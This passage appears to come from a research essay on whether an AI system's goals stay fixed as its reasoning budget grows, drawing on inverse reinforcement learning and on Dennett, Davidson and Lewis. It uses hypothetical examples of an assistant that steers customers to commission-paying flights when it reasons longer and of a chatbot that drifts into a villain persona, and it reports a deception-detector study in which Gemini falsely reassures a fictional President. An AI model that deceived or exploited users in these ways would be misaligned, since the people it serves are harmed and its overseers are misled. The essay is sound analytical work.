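This ambiguity can remain even when we look at more than one reasoning budget. Suppose we know what a travel assistant would recommend for every possible request, both when it reasons briefly and when it reasons at length. It recommends the cheapest flight after brief reasoning, but after long reasoning it recommends a more expensive one that pays a commission to the company running the assistant.

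We can assign the assistant a reward of 1 for recommending the flight it chooses after long reasoning and 0 for recommending any other. On this account, the assistant wanted commission from the start, and longer reasoning improved its choices by giving it time to work out which flights paid commission. We can instead assign the reward of 1 to the flight it chooses after brief reasoning. On that account, the assistant wanted to save customers money all along, and longer reasoning made its choices worse. The reward stays fixed in both accounts, but the invariance claim is true only in the first. A third account applies the greedy pair separately at each reasoning budget, and on that account the goal changed.

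The same construction works for any two policies that differ. A preference for simplicity does not rule it out, because the planner can take the budget as a second input, ignore the reward as before, and output the policy for that budget.

Testing a third reasoning budget can rule out the claim that the assistant pursued one goal with better reasoning at each step. Suppose it recommends the cheapest flight on a small reasoning budget, the commission flight on a medium one, and the cheapest flight again on a large one. No single reward makes both changes improvements, since the second undoes the first. An interpreter can still say that the goal never changed and that the reasoning got worse before it recovered. The observations conflict with a fixed goal only if we also assume that more thinking always helps.

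### What behaviour on a small budget can reveal

These constructions rely on allowing any planner. If we assume a particular kind of planner, its behaviour on a small budget can distinguish between rewards that would lead to the same behaviour with an unlimited budget. The clearest example comes from reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to help a system learn.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the extra rewards that can be added without changing which policy is optimal. Each state s is given a number Φ(s), called a potential, and the agent receives an extra reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever it moves from state s to state s′. If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, the extra reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Apart from rescaling the reward, this is the only kind of change that preserves the optimal policy in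 every environment.

Suppose an agent can go left, where it receives rewards of 1 and then 0, or right, where it receives rewards of 0 and then 3. We give the state reached by going right a potential of 3 and all other states 0.

| Route | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, original reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, original reward | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Left, shaped reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
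| Right, shaped reward | 3 | 0 | 3 |

An agent that looks two steps ahead goes right under both rewards, because the totals are the same. An agent that looks one step ahead goes left under the original reward and right under the shaped one. So if a system goes left when it can look one step ahead and right when it can look two, we can rule out the shaped reward, which we could not do from its two-step behaviour alone.

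Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, write out why this happens. When a planner adds up the shaping terms over *h* steps, the potentials in the middle cancel and the sum is

γ^h Φ(s_{t+h}) − Φ(s_t),

where s_t is the current state and s_{t+h} is the state in which the planner stops looking. The second term is the same for every option. The first works as a bonus for wherever the planner stops. In the example, a planner that looks two steps ahead reaches the end of the task by either route, so the bonus makes no difference to its choice.

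In a chess program, the evaluation function acts as the potential. An agent that looks one step ahead and goes right may therefore have the original reward and a built-in estimate that the state on the right is worth 3, so it compares 0 + 3 with 1. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved a similar result about learning. A system that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with value estimates based on the potential, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable.

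The potential can thus count as part of the reward or part of the planner, and we can rule out one option only by assuming something about the planner. This ambiguity weakens the invariance claim less than the earlier ones do, because the reward stays the same at every budget on both accounts. The accounts differ on whether the agent values being in the state on the right or expects something good to follow from it. Kim and colleagues settle this by stipulation, setting the potential to zero and using a separate component for each planning depth to estimate what lies beyond that depth.

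### Methods that infer the goal and the budget together

An agent's behaviour may not determine its reward, even if the observer knows what kind of planner the agent has. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that, if an agent chooses better actions with higher probability according to a known formula, its behaviour in one environment identifies its reward only up to a potential.

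A second agent can remove this freedom. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers two agents of this kind that are assumed to share a reward but discount the future at different rates. Under a technical condition, either no reward fits both agents or the reward is unique up to an added constant. Steep discounting resembles a short planning horizon, so this is close to observing one system on two budgets. The outcome is much better than in the case of the travel assistant because the observer knows the planners in advance.

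Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied the case where the observer does not know the agents' discount rates. If the observer assumes the wrong rates, there may be no reward that fits, or exactly one that fits but is false. In their experiments with more than two agents, only a small range of discount rates allowed any reward that fitted all the agents, so the observer could often recover both the rates and the reward.

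Discounting is only a rough stand-in for limited computation. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, model the search itself. In their example, an agent in a maze heads for an orange star when both it and a blue star are easy to find, but for the blue star when the orange one requires a longer search. No reward makes all of the agent's routes optimal, but a preference for orange combined with a limited search explains them. The team also simulated five agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits, and tried to infer their search budgets and rewards from their movements. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next actions, compared with 20% for a model that treats mistakes as random noise. The test conditions were ideal because the simulated agents used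 exactly the search procedure that the method assumed.

Kim and colleagues applied a similar idea to people, using records of 52 participants who crossed a simulated road and 47 who drove on a simulated highway. Their model combines planners of different depths that share one reward. In the crossing task, it predicted 65% of choices, compared with 55% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. In the driving task, it predicted 72%, compared with 63%. But a network that learned to copy the participants, with no reward or planner, did better on both tasks, at 69% and 79%. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that people had the reward the model inferred.

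The shared reward is an assumption in all of these methods. Kim and colleagues base theirs on an earlier psychological experiment, in which a mixture of strategies that pursue the same reward to different depths fitted people's choices better than any single strategy. That is some evidence for the assumption in people, but it can't be taken for granted when the question is whether a network keeps its goals as it thinks for longer. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which deals with games with several players, also needs a premise about how well the players reason, namely that at least some of them are approximately optimal.

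Some purposes do not require a unique reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences and beliefs, reports a proof that rewards learned in sufficiently varied environments will carry over to new ones, even if the data do not fully identify those rewards. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an AI might take when its past behaviour does not fully reveal its model of the world. A developer who only wants to know whether a model might behave dangerously on a larger budget could use a range of possible actions, if it was narrow enough.

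### Normative assumptions

As a remedy, Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about when someone has made a mistake. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods such as chocolate and wine. Most of us would call this a bias rather than conclude that people with high numbers enjoy paying more, but either explanation can be written as a planner–reward pair.

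The normative assumption that AI systems make better choices when they think more is half of the invariance claim, so we can't use it to show that the claim is true. If we did assume it, we would conclude that the travel assistant's goal was to earn commission all along. We would need an independent reason to think that the assistant's long reasoning was better than its short reasoning, such as fewer errors about fares and dates. Even then, its goal might have changed as well.

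### Objections to the argument

The result assumes that the observer knows only the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann show how much depends on this with a poker example. Alice holds a hand that loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Her call fits two accounts. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. If we could read the procedure in her head, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when this is above 50%, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below 50%. This would tell us what she wants, provided that we had correctly understood what each part of the procedure represents. In the terms used earlier, the theorem shows that behaviour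 leaves goals underdetermined. To show that goals are indeterminate, one would have to argue that the internal facts don't settle them either.

The simplicity argument shows only that the three pairs in the table are nearly as simple as the simplest pair, so a sensible pair could still be the simplest. This seems likely for a chess program. The shortest program that produces its moves is presumably a search plus a rule for scoring finished games, and the pairs in the table would have to contain that program and a few extra lines. A strict preference for the shortest description would then favour the sensible pair, though only by a small margin.

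Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the human case is different. A sensible pair for a person implies how biased each of their decisions is, and they argue that this takes a great deal of information beyond the policy. The chess program is one reason for doubt, since its search and scoring rule also imply which of its moves are mistakes, and this adds nothing to the program's length. It is unclear which case a trained network resembles. The shortest description of its behaviour might contain a search and a goal, or it might be a compressed version of its weights that doesn't separate the two.

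A broader objection is that the same argument would imply that physics has no real laws, which nobody concludes. We could divide the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws in equally degenerate ways, for instance by saying that the universe began empty and that its only law is a list of everything that happened afterwards. But a physicist can set up new initial conditions and see what follows, whereas the list covers only one history.

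The corresponding test for a planner is to give it a different reward. A planner is defined by what it does with every reward function, but an agent's policy shows what the planner does with only one. We can test a chess program by editing the rule that scores finished games so that it rewards losing. If the program starts playing to lose, its planner is not indifferent to the reward. A trained network usually has no separate reward to edit, and retraining it on a new reward may also change how it reasons.

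## The view that goals depend on the best interpretation of behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a chess engine's moves fit a goal of losing as well as a goal of winning, if we can describe its reasoning however we like. A realist about goals would say that only one of these descriptions matches what goes on inside the engine. An interpretivist would say that the engine lacks the goal of losing simply because that goal belongs to a worse interpretation. On this view, whether more thinking leaves a network's goals unchanged depends on what makes one interpretation better than another, and on whether the best interpretations agree.

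### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. In the physical stance, the predictor uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, the predictor assumes that the system will work as its designer intended, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. In the intentional stance, the predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and expects it to pursue those desires in light of those beliefs.

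Dennett argues that a system really does have beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. One of his examples is a chess computer that won't take your knight because it knows it would then lose its rook, and doesn't want that.

This view doesn't give goals to everything we can describe as having them, because the description must also help us predict behaviour. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which we could describe as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believing that it is already there. We would correctly predict that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. The degenerate planner–reward pairs have the same fault, because an interpreter who gives a reward of 1 to whatever the system does must first know what it does.

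Dennett also tells of a programmer who said that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is useful to an opponent, who can count on chasing the queen around the board, even though no such rule appears in the program's code. An interpretivist can still count getting the queen out early as one of the program's goals, but the remark also fits a reading on which the program has a mistaken opinion about openings. If the program stopped bringing its queen out early when it searched deeper, it would have lost a goal on the first reading and corrected a mistake on the second.

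*True Believers* gives little help with such cases. The interpreter starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and revises that assumption downward as circumstances require. But Dennett sets aside the problems that arise when a system has limited powers of inference, and a thinking budget changes those limits.

### Patterns with noise

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) explains more precisely when an interpretation describes something real. It shows several frames of 900 dots, all made by a program that draws alternating blocks of ten black and ten white dots and adds a different amount of random noise to each frame. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. Giving the rule and then the exceptions takes fewer, unless there are so many exceptions that listing them takes as many bits as the rule saves, as in the noisiest frame. On this account, a pattern is real if some description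 of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it.

Beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in behaviour. When we describe someone by what they want, we leave out a great deal and get some predictions wrong, and we treat the errors as noise. Two people may reasonably disagree about what is pattern and what is noise. In one of Dennett's examples, Jones predicts a series of dots using a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown finds further structure in what Jones ignores. Brown's predictions are more accurate but take more work. Both could get rich by betting on the next dot, and Dennett counts both patterns as real.

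### Davidson and the temperature scales

Donald Davidson approached the subject through language, imagining an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of what a speaker means or believes. He called the interpreter's task radical interpretation. *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that the interpreter's evidence can't include details of the speaker's beliefs and intentions, so the interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together. To begin, the interpreter follows a principle of charity and looks for an account on which the speaker is consistent, is mostly right, and values what the interpreter considers good.

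More than one account may pass this test. Davidson did not think this made beliefs any less real. He compared the rival accounts to temperature scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature, such as 0 °C and 32 °F.

The comparison bears on the invariance claim because some statements about temperature are true on every scale and others aren't. Air that stays at 10 °C also stays at 50 °F, but if it warms to 20 °C, the number doubles in Celsius and rises only from 50 to 68 in Fahrenheit. Similarly, if rival interpretations of a network differ only in the zero point and unit of its utilities, they will imply the same answer about whether its goals changed. The face-value and discounted accounts of the agent with the fair coin differ by more than that, which is why they could imply different answers.

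Dennett thinks the temperature comparison makes the disagreement look too harmless. He imagines Brown and Jones interpreting the behaviour of a woman called Ella. Their accounts agree in outline but treat different parts of her behaviour as noise, so they sometimes make different predictions, even about whether she will take her own life. Each can attribute his own wrong predictions to noise. Their records may be equally good in the long run, and their errors may not show either of them how to improve. Dennett holds that no deeper fact would then make one of them right about what Ella believes and wants.

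In a footnote he describes two people who agree on everything a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and therefore about which of its outputs are errors. He says that the question of which program it is really running has no answer. Two people could disagree in the same way about whether the travel assistant's cheap recommendations after brief reasoning were mistakes or reflected its goals.

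### Lewis's constraints on the interpreter

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks how far the complete physical facts about a man called Karl settle what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. These facts include Karl's history and everything inside his head. Lewis is asking how the physical facts determine Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings, not how anyone could find out about them. He says that whatever the physical facts leave unsettled about them is indeterminate.

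Lewis proposes six constraints on an interpretation, four of which concern language. Karl should mostly try to speak truthfully, the meanings of his sentences should follow from a finite set of rules, his beliefs should normally show in what he says, and his attitudes should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours. A fifth, the Rationalization Principle, is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis would spell this out with expected utility, so on its own it still lets us change the probabilities we attribute to Karl and compensate by changing his utilities.

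The remaining constraint is charity, which in Lewis's version allows Karl to disagree with us. A single method of learning from evidence should lead roughly to our beliefs from our evidence and to Karl's beliefs from his. A single system of basic values should also yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and Karl's desires when combined with his. The match is only rough because Karl's upbringing may have given him different basic values, such as a liking for raw eel.

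An interpreter could also apply charity to one network on two budgets, though Lewis used it to compare one person with another and did not propose this use. A single system of basic values, combined with what the network believes on each budget, should then yield roughly what it wants on each. This is very nearly the invariance claim, so the interpreter would have assumed most of that claim before looking at the network.

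It is also unclear how much of the original principle applies to AI. Lewis based his constraints on common-sense beliefs about people, and training may give a network basic values very different from ours.

### Interpreting budgets separately or together

Several interpretations may satisfy the constraints equally well. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, says that if the best interpretations conflict, the attitudes of the person being interpreted are indeterminate to that extent. The claim that the network kept its goals is therefore determinately true if it is true on all the best interpretations, determinately false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate if it is true on only some.

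Lewis also mentions a more daring option, on which Karl has every attitude that any of the best interpretations gives him. If, on one of the best interpretations, the travel assistant always wanted commission and, on another, it always wanted low fares, it would always want both. Its goals would be the same on every budget, but nobody could use them to predict which flight it would recommend.

An interpreter could find the best interpretation for each reasoning budget separately and compare the results. For the travel assistant, this would probably give a goal of low fares after brief reasoning and a goal of commission after long reasoning. But this method tends to find too many changes of goal, because a charitable interpreter looks for good reasons behind whatever the system does. If the interpreter sees only a small budget, the system's errors start to look like desires. For example, a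 chess engine that searches to depth 4 may take a pawn and miss a forced mate. Someone who had seen it play only at that depth might conclude that its goal was to capture pawns. Most people who had also watched it at depth 12 would say that it wanted to win at both depths.

Lewis favours a single scheme that assigns attitudes to physical states, judged by how well it does across different times, circumstances and individuals of the same kind. He compares this to interpreting a mass-produced calculator. In normal machines of one model, a certain hardware state means that a particular number is in memory. A defective machine in the same state also has that number in memory, even if the state doesn't have its usual effects. In the same way, we can interpret a move at depth 4 as a failed attempt to win because that interpretation makes the best sense of the engine's play at all depths.

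An interpreter who interprets all the budgets together can still find more than one goal, because a scheme can assign different goals to different states, and so to different budgets. The pressure towards a single goal comes from charity, if we apply it between budgets, and from a preference for simple schemes. If nothing limits that pressure, the interpreter will always keep the goal fixed and attribute every difference to errors. The invariance claim will then be true by stipulation, even for the chess program that plays to lose when it searches beyond depth 10. To learn anything from the method, we need to make errors count against an interpretation.

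### When a second goal is worth its cost

Dennett's test for real patterns suggests comparing interpretations by counting the bits needed to record their errors. Suppose a travel assistant repeatedly chooses between two flights. After long reasoning, it reliably recommends the flight that pays commission. We also have 1,000 recommendations that it made after brief reasoning. If we say that its goal is to earn commission in both cases, we predict 70% of these 1,000 correctly. If we say that it has a separate goal of low fares when it reasons briefly, we predict 90%.

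When an interpretation gets a proportion *q* of *N* two-way choices wrong, and the errors follow no pattern, the number of bits needed to record the exact choices is about

*N* × [−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)].

| Account of the 1,000 short-budget choices | Predicted correctly | Bits to record the choices |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 50% | 1,000 |
| Same goal as after long reasoning | 70% | 881 |
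| Separate goal for the short budget | 90% | 469 |

The separate goal saves about 412 bits, but we also have to describe it. The shared goal adds no bits because we already describe it for the long budget. If the separate goal takes 100 bits to describe, the total is 569, and the better interpretation is that the assistant's goal changed. If it takes 500 bits, the total is 969, and the better interpretation is that the assistant wanted commission all along and often failed to recommend the right flight.

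This lets interpretivists find that a goal changed without interpreting each budget in isolation. It also shows how they might disagree. At 500 bits, the separate goal gives a longer description than the shared one, but still a shorter one than the plain list of 1,000 bits, so both count as real patterns for Dennett. He leaves the choice between real patterns to the observer's practical needs, and a developer worried about rare bad recommendations might well prefer the more accurate account despite its length. Lewis's method would accept only the best scheme, so it would give a definite verdict unless there was a tie.

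The length of a goal's description depends on the interpreter's language. An interpreter with a word for "price" can describe the goal of low fares briefly, while one whose vocabulary covers only airports, departure times and seat numbers would need a long formula that happens to pick out cheap flights. If the first description takes 20 bits and the second takes 600, the two interpreters will disagree after 1,000 choices about whether the assistant's goal changed.

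More evidence can end this disagreement. The separate goal saves about 0.41 bits with each further choice, so the second person should accept it after about 1,455 choices if it keeps predicting as well. A change of language can add at most the fixed length of a translation from one language to the other, while the saving grows with the number of choices. The language matters for longer when the accounts predict almost equally well. An improvement in accuracy from 89% to 90%, for example, saves only 31 bits in 1,000 choices.

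More choices of the same kind cannot decide between two interpretations that predict them equally well. A rival interpretation might be that the assistant always wants commission but, after brief reasoning, has not yet looked up which flights pay it and usually falls back on the cheapest. If this also predicts 90% of the choices, it saves the same 412 bits. Which interpretation is better then depends on whether this shortcut or the original interpretation's extra goal takes fewer bits to describe, and two people with different vocabularies could disagree about that indefinitely.

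The chess program that plays to lose beyond depth 10 is a similar case. We can say that it now wants to lose, or that it still wants to win but picks the worst moves. The principle of charity favours the first description because it makes the program rational. But both descriptions predict the same moves and are about equally short, so comparing their lengths gives no reason to prefer the first.

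### The charge that goals are in the eye of the interpreter

If the goals attributed to a system can depend on the interpreter's vocabulary, a critic may say that they belong to the interpreter and not to the system. Dennett reports a version of this objection from Robert Nozick, in which Martians know enough physics to predict every human movement from the particles involved, much as an engineer predicts a thermostat. The Martians would have no use for the intentional stance. It seems to follow that humans have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who can't do the physics.

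Dennett replies that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective matter. Suppose a Martian could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. If the Martian didn't see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market, it would miss a real pattern. Likewise, someone who calculated all of the travel assistant's recommendations from its weights might never notice that they follow price.

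This is a good answer to the suggestion that nothing would have goals if nobody were interpreting. It doesn't show that there is only one best interpretation, and Dennett doesn't say there is. He allows that two rival schemes may do about equally well, and regards this as another objective fact about the person. But to evaluate the invariance claim, we need to know whether the best schemes agree about when a goal has changed, and they may not, even if each pattern is objective.

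Dennett expected serious rival interpretations to be rare for human beings, because people have so many connections to the world. A thermostat's internal state could be about the temperature of a room, the water in a tank or the speed of a train, depending on what we attach it to. If we gave it eyes, ears, some geography and the job of buying its own fuel, far fewer interpretations would fit. Language models have turned out to be difficult to interpret, although by that standard they should be fairly easy, since they can discuss almost anything.

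### Language models with unknown beliefs and goals

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) ask how researchers could test a tool for detecting when an AI is being deceptive. Researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the labels depend on what the model believes and wants. Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's view, treating beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, we are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires, and have only its actions as evidence.

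Even a chatbot's actions are hard to interpret, because they consist of what it says. In one test prompt, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The prompt doesn't instruct it to lie, but mentions that nobody else knows about a certain incident and that power cuts could explain any oddities in the security records. The President then asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but wrote the answer like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and expression. The test would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real.

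A different prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. After the fictional scenarios, Gemini nearly always gave its real identity when told to stop role-playing, but after the Qwen prompt it was hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues suggest that this prompt changed what the model believed about itself. A false statement may therefore be a lie, a line in a story or an honest mistake that the prompt caused.

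The same difficulty affects comparisons between thinking budgets. A model might give the President a false answer after brief reasoning and a true one after long reasoning. It may have wanted to give him a suitable answer both times, but taken the scene for fiction at first and decided after more thought that the question was genuine. Or it may have wanted to deceive him at first and lost that desire as it thought. An interpreter can't settle this just by asking the model whether it finds the scenario realistic, because being asked may prompt it to consider the matter for the first time, as Smith and colleagues point out.

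Models that use tools give the interpreter more evidence. A coding agent may do something that contradicts what it says, which is some evidence of what it believes. Smith and colleagues think this makes such models worth studying, but warn that apparent deception in realistic settings has more possible explanations.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, are more confident about language agents, programs that add a memory and a planning routine to a language model. In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent had a written description of its life and goals. One agent, whose goals included planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that its behaviour would be very hard to explain without that goal, so an interpretivist should say that the agent wanted to hold the party.

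They reach the same conclusion from dispositionalism, the view that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On both views, an agent's goals depend on how it would act in many circumstances, and it needs no particular internal structure to have them.

An interpretivist will treat a sentence such as "you want to plan a party" as stating the agent's goal only while the agent's behaviour fits it. The sentence stays the same when the agent's thinking budget increases, but if the agent then spent the whole day on something else, the sentence would not show that its goal was unchanged.

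### The model or the character it plays

We also have to decide what we are interpreting. Murray Shanahan has argued that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, and that the same model can play many others. David Chalmers has asked what we are talking to when we talk to a language model. The candidates include the trained model, which takes part in many conversations at once, and the thread of a single conversation.

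The invariance claim can be true of one candidate and false of another. Consider a model that answers as a helpful assistant after brief reasoning but starts writing as a film villain during long reasoning. If we interpret the characters, neither changed its goals, and one replaced the other. If we interpret the conversation as one continuing agent, its goals changed. If we interpret the model across all its conversations, we may find only a tendency to speak in whatever voice suits the text so far. That tendency may well be the same on every reasoning budget, but a developer can learn very little from it about what the model will do on a larger one.

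Lewis noticed a similar problem with people. His method judges a scheme by how well it fits others of Karl's kind, and it may be unclear which group that is. If conflicting schemes fit different groups best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate for that reason too. For a language model, the group might be every conversation that uses the same weights, or only those in which the model plays the same character. A developer who tested the assistant while giving it little time to think can at least say which group the tests were about. If they were about the assistant character, the developer also needs to know how reliably the model will keep playing it when it has more time to think.

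## The view that goals are fixed by how a system responds to changed circumstances

Longer reasoning might change the travel assistant's goal, or the assistant might have aimed to earn commission all along and only needed time to find out which flights pay it. We can't distinguish these possibilities by watching it make more recommendations, but we could tell it at the start which flights pay commission and see what it recommends when it reasons briefly.

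Experiments like this are central to one realist view, which holds that a system's goal is the outcome it keeps steering towards when its situation, means and information vary. How a system would respond to a change is a fact about the system, even if nobody interprets the system or makes the change. The view doesn't require any particular internal structure, so a network with no separate store of values could still have a definite goal.

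### Changing the outcome's worth or the action's effect

Psychologists developed experiments of this kind for animals. A rat may press a lever because it wants food and expects the lever to produce it, or it may press out of habit. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* gives two criteria for goal-directed behaviour. The behaviour must reflect knowledge of the action's outcome, and the animal must want that outcome at the time. The first is roughly a belief and the second a value, and there is a test for each.

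Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal's actions depend on the value of their rewards. In the typical version that *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes, an animal learns two actions with different rewards, such as pressing a lever for food pellets and pulling a chain for sucrose solution. The experimenter then lets it have as much of one reward as it wants. If the animal was pressing the lever to get pellets, it should press less after filling up on them. Experimenters usually withhold both rewards during this test, so that the animal has to rely on what it already knows about each action.

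Contingency degradation tests the belief that pressing the lever produces pellets. The pellets stay as attractive as before, but the animal now gets them whether or not it presses. An animal that pressed in order to get pellets will press less. *Controlling one's world* used this test on marmosets by giving them free juice of the kind they had been working for.

An experimenter can change what an outcome is worth to people just by telling them its value has changed. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, participants learned which outcome they got by tilting a vending machine left and which by tilting it right. The researchers then told them that one outcome was worth fewer credits and let them choose without feedback. A similar test would be easy to run on a language model.

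Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a strict rule they had proposed five years earlier, that we should not explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires unless experiments show that the action depends on both. In one of their examples, a pigeon had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and pecked at the signal. The experimenter then began to withhold the food whenever the pigeon pecked. After a while the pigeon stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, so it resumed. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

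If a pigeon pecked in order to get food, getting food by not pecking would not make it start pecking again. The actual pigeon's behaviour had looked sensible only because approaching a sign of food is usually a good way to get food. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that we can tell the two kinds of behaviour apart only where actions have unusual consequences.

A failed test is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Heyes and Dickinson acknowledge, when behaviour doesn't change, the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. For example, making a rat thirsty instead of hungry ought to change how much it wants sucrose solution, but this affects how hard the rat works for the solution only if it has previously had a chance to consume both sucrose solution and food pellets while thirsty.

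### Causal definitions of agency and goal-directedness

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to AI. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. A mouse that wants cheese should switch to choosing left if either the cheese is usually on the left or the ice is so slippery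 that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

This test is fair only if the mouse knows about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes an agent learns of before it settles on a policy from changes someone makes afterwards without its knowledge. If someone secretly moves the cheese, a mouse that still goes right may want cheese as much as ever.

They also have a test for whether the mouse values something for its own sake. The experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, it valued its position only as a means of getting cheese. This makes Bostrom's distinction between final goals and subgoals testable by experiment.

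Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under several assumptions, including that agents maximise expected utility after every change. That assumption is a serious restriction here, because a system with a small thinking budget will often make mistakes.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, allow for mistakes. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it optimises a given utility function than by guessing at random. For a single decision, the supposed system chooses action *a* with probability proportional to

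exp(β × expected utility of *a*),

where β represents its competence. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The score is the average log probability that this model gives to the real choices, using whichever β fits best, minus the average log probability from random guessing. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69.

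Because this measure separates the utility function from β, the invariance claim can be stated neatly as the claim that one utility function fits best at every thinking budget and only β rises. But a system that reliably avoids an outcome scores as highly as one that reliably achieves it. The chess program that plays to lose when it searches beyond depth 10 could get a high score for winning at every depth, with a positive β at depth 4 and a negative one at depth 12. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving a negative score to any system that does worse than chance, and this would expose the reversal.

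We also can't detect a change of goal just by checking whether the score changed. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made a task easier by enlarging the area that counted as the goal. The score for the task's own reward fell, even though the policies they tested were optimal, because doing well had become weaker evidence of deliberate effort. The score also covers only the situations the system reaches, so two almost identical policies can score very differently if their first steps lead them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the circumstances might separate a system's true goals from ones that merely fit its behaviour so far, but they leave this to future work.

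### Recovering a system's expectations from its choices

To compare a system's goals in different circumstances, we need to know what the system expects to happen in each. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that an agent that does well enough under a wide range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, which represents the effects of intervening on that environment. The paper also gives a procedure for recovering the model from the agent's choices, by mixing two conditions in different proportions and finding the mixture at which the agent's choice switches.

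An example with invented numbers shows how this works. In condition A, a mouse assigns some probability *x*, unknown to us, to the cheese being on the left. In condition B, the cheese is certainly on the right. We tell the mouse that A holds with probability *q* and B otherwise, so its probability for the left becomes *qx*. It should go left when *qx* is more than 1/2. If it switches at *q* = 0.625, then *x* = 0.8.

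The procedure assumes a particular utility function. If the mouse values the cheese on the left twice as much, it should go left when *qx* is more than 1/3, and the same switching point implies that *x* is only about 0.53. We could find out how much it values each piece by mixing B with a third condition, in which the cheese is certainly on the left. A switch at equal odds would show that it values the two pieces equally. Controlled changes can therefore separate beliefs from values where ordinary observation can't, as long as the mouse believes the odds we give it.

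### Two world models for one medical AI

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, makes these assumptions explicit and studies how well we can predict what an AI will do in a new environment from its past behaviour. In its setup, the AI has a causal model of the world and makes the decision that the model predicts will give the highest average utility. The model is grounded, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. The observer sees the decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility, which lies between 0 and 1.

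In their main example, an AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The AI's utility is 1 if the patient has a good outcome and 0 otherwise. The hospital then considers using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one particular level. Two different world models fit everything that anyone has observed:

| | Good outcomes with treatment 0 | Good outcomes with treatment 1 |
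|---|---|---|
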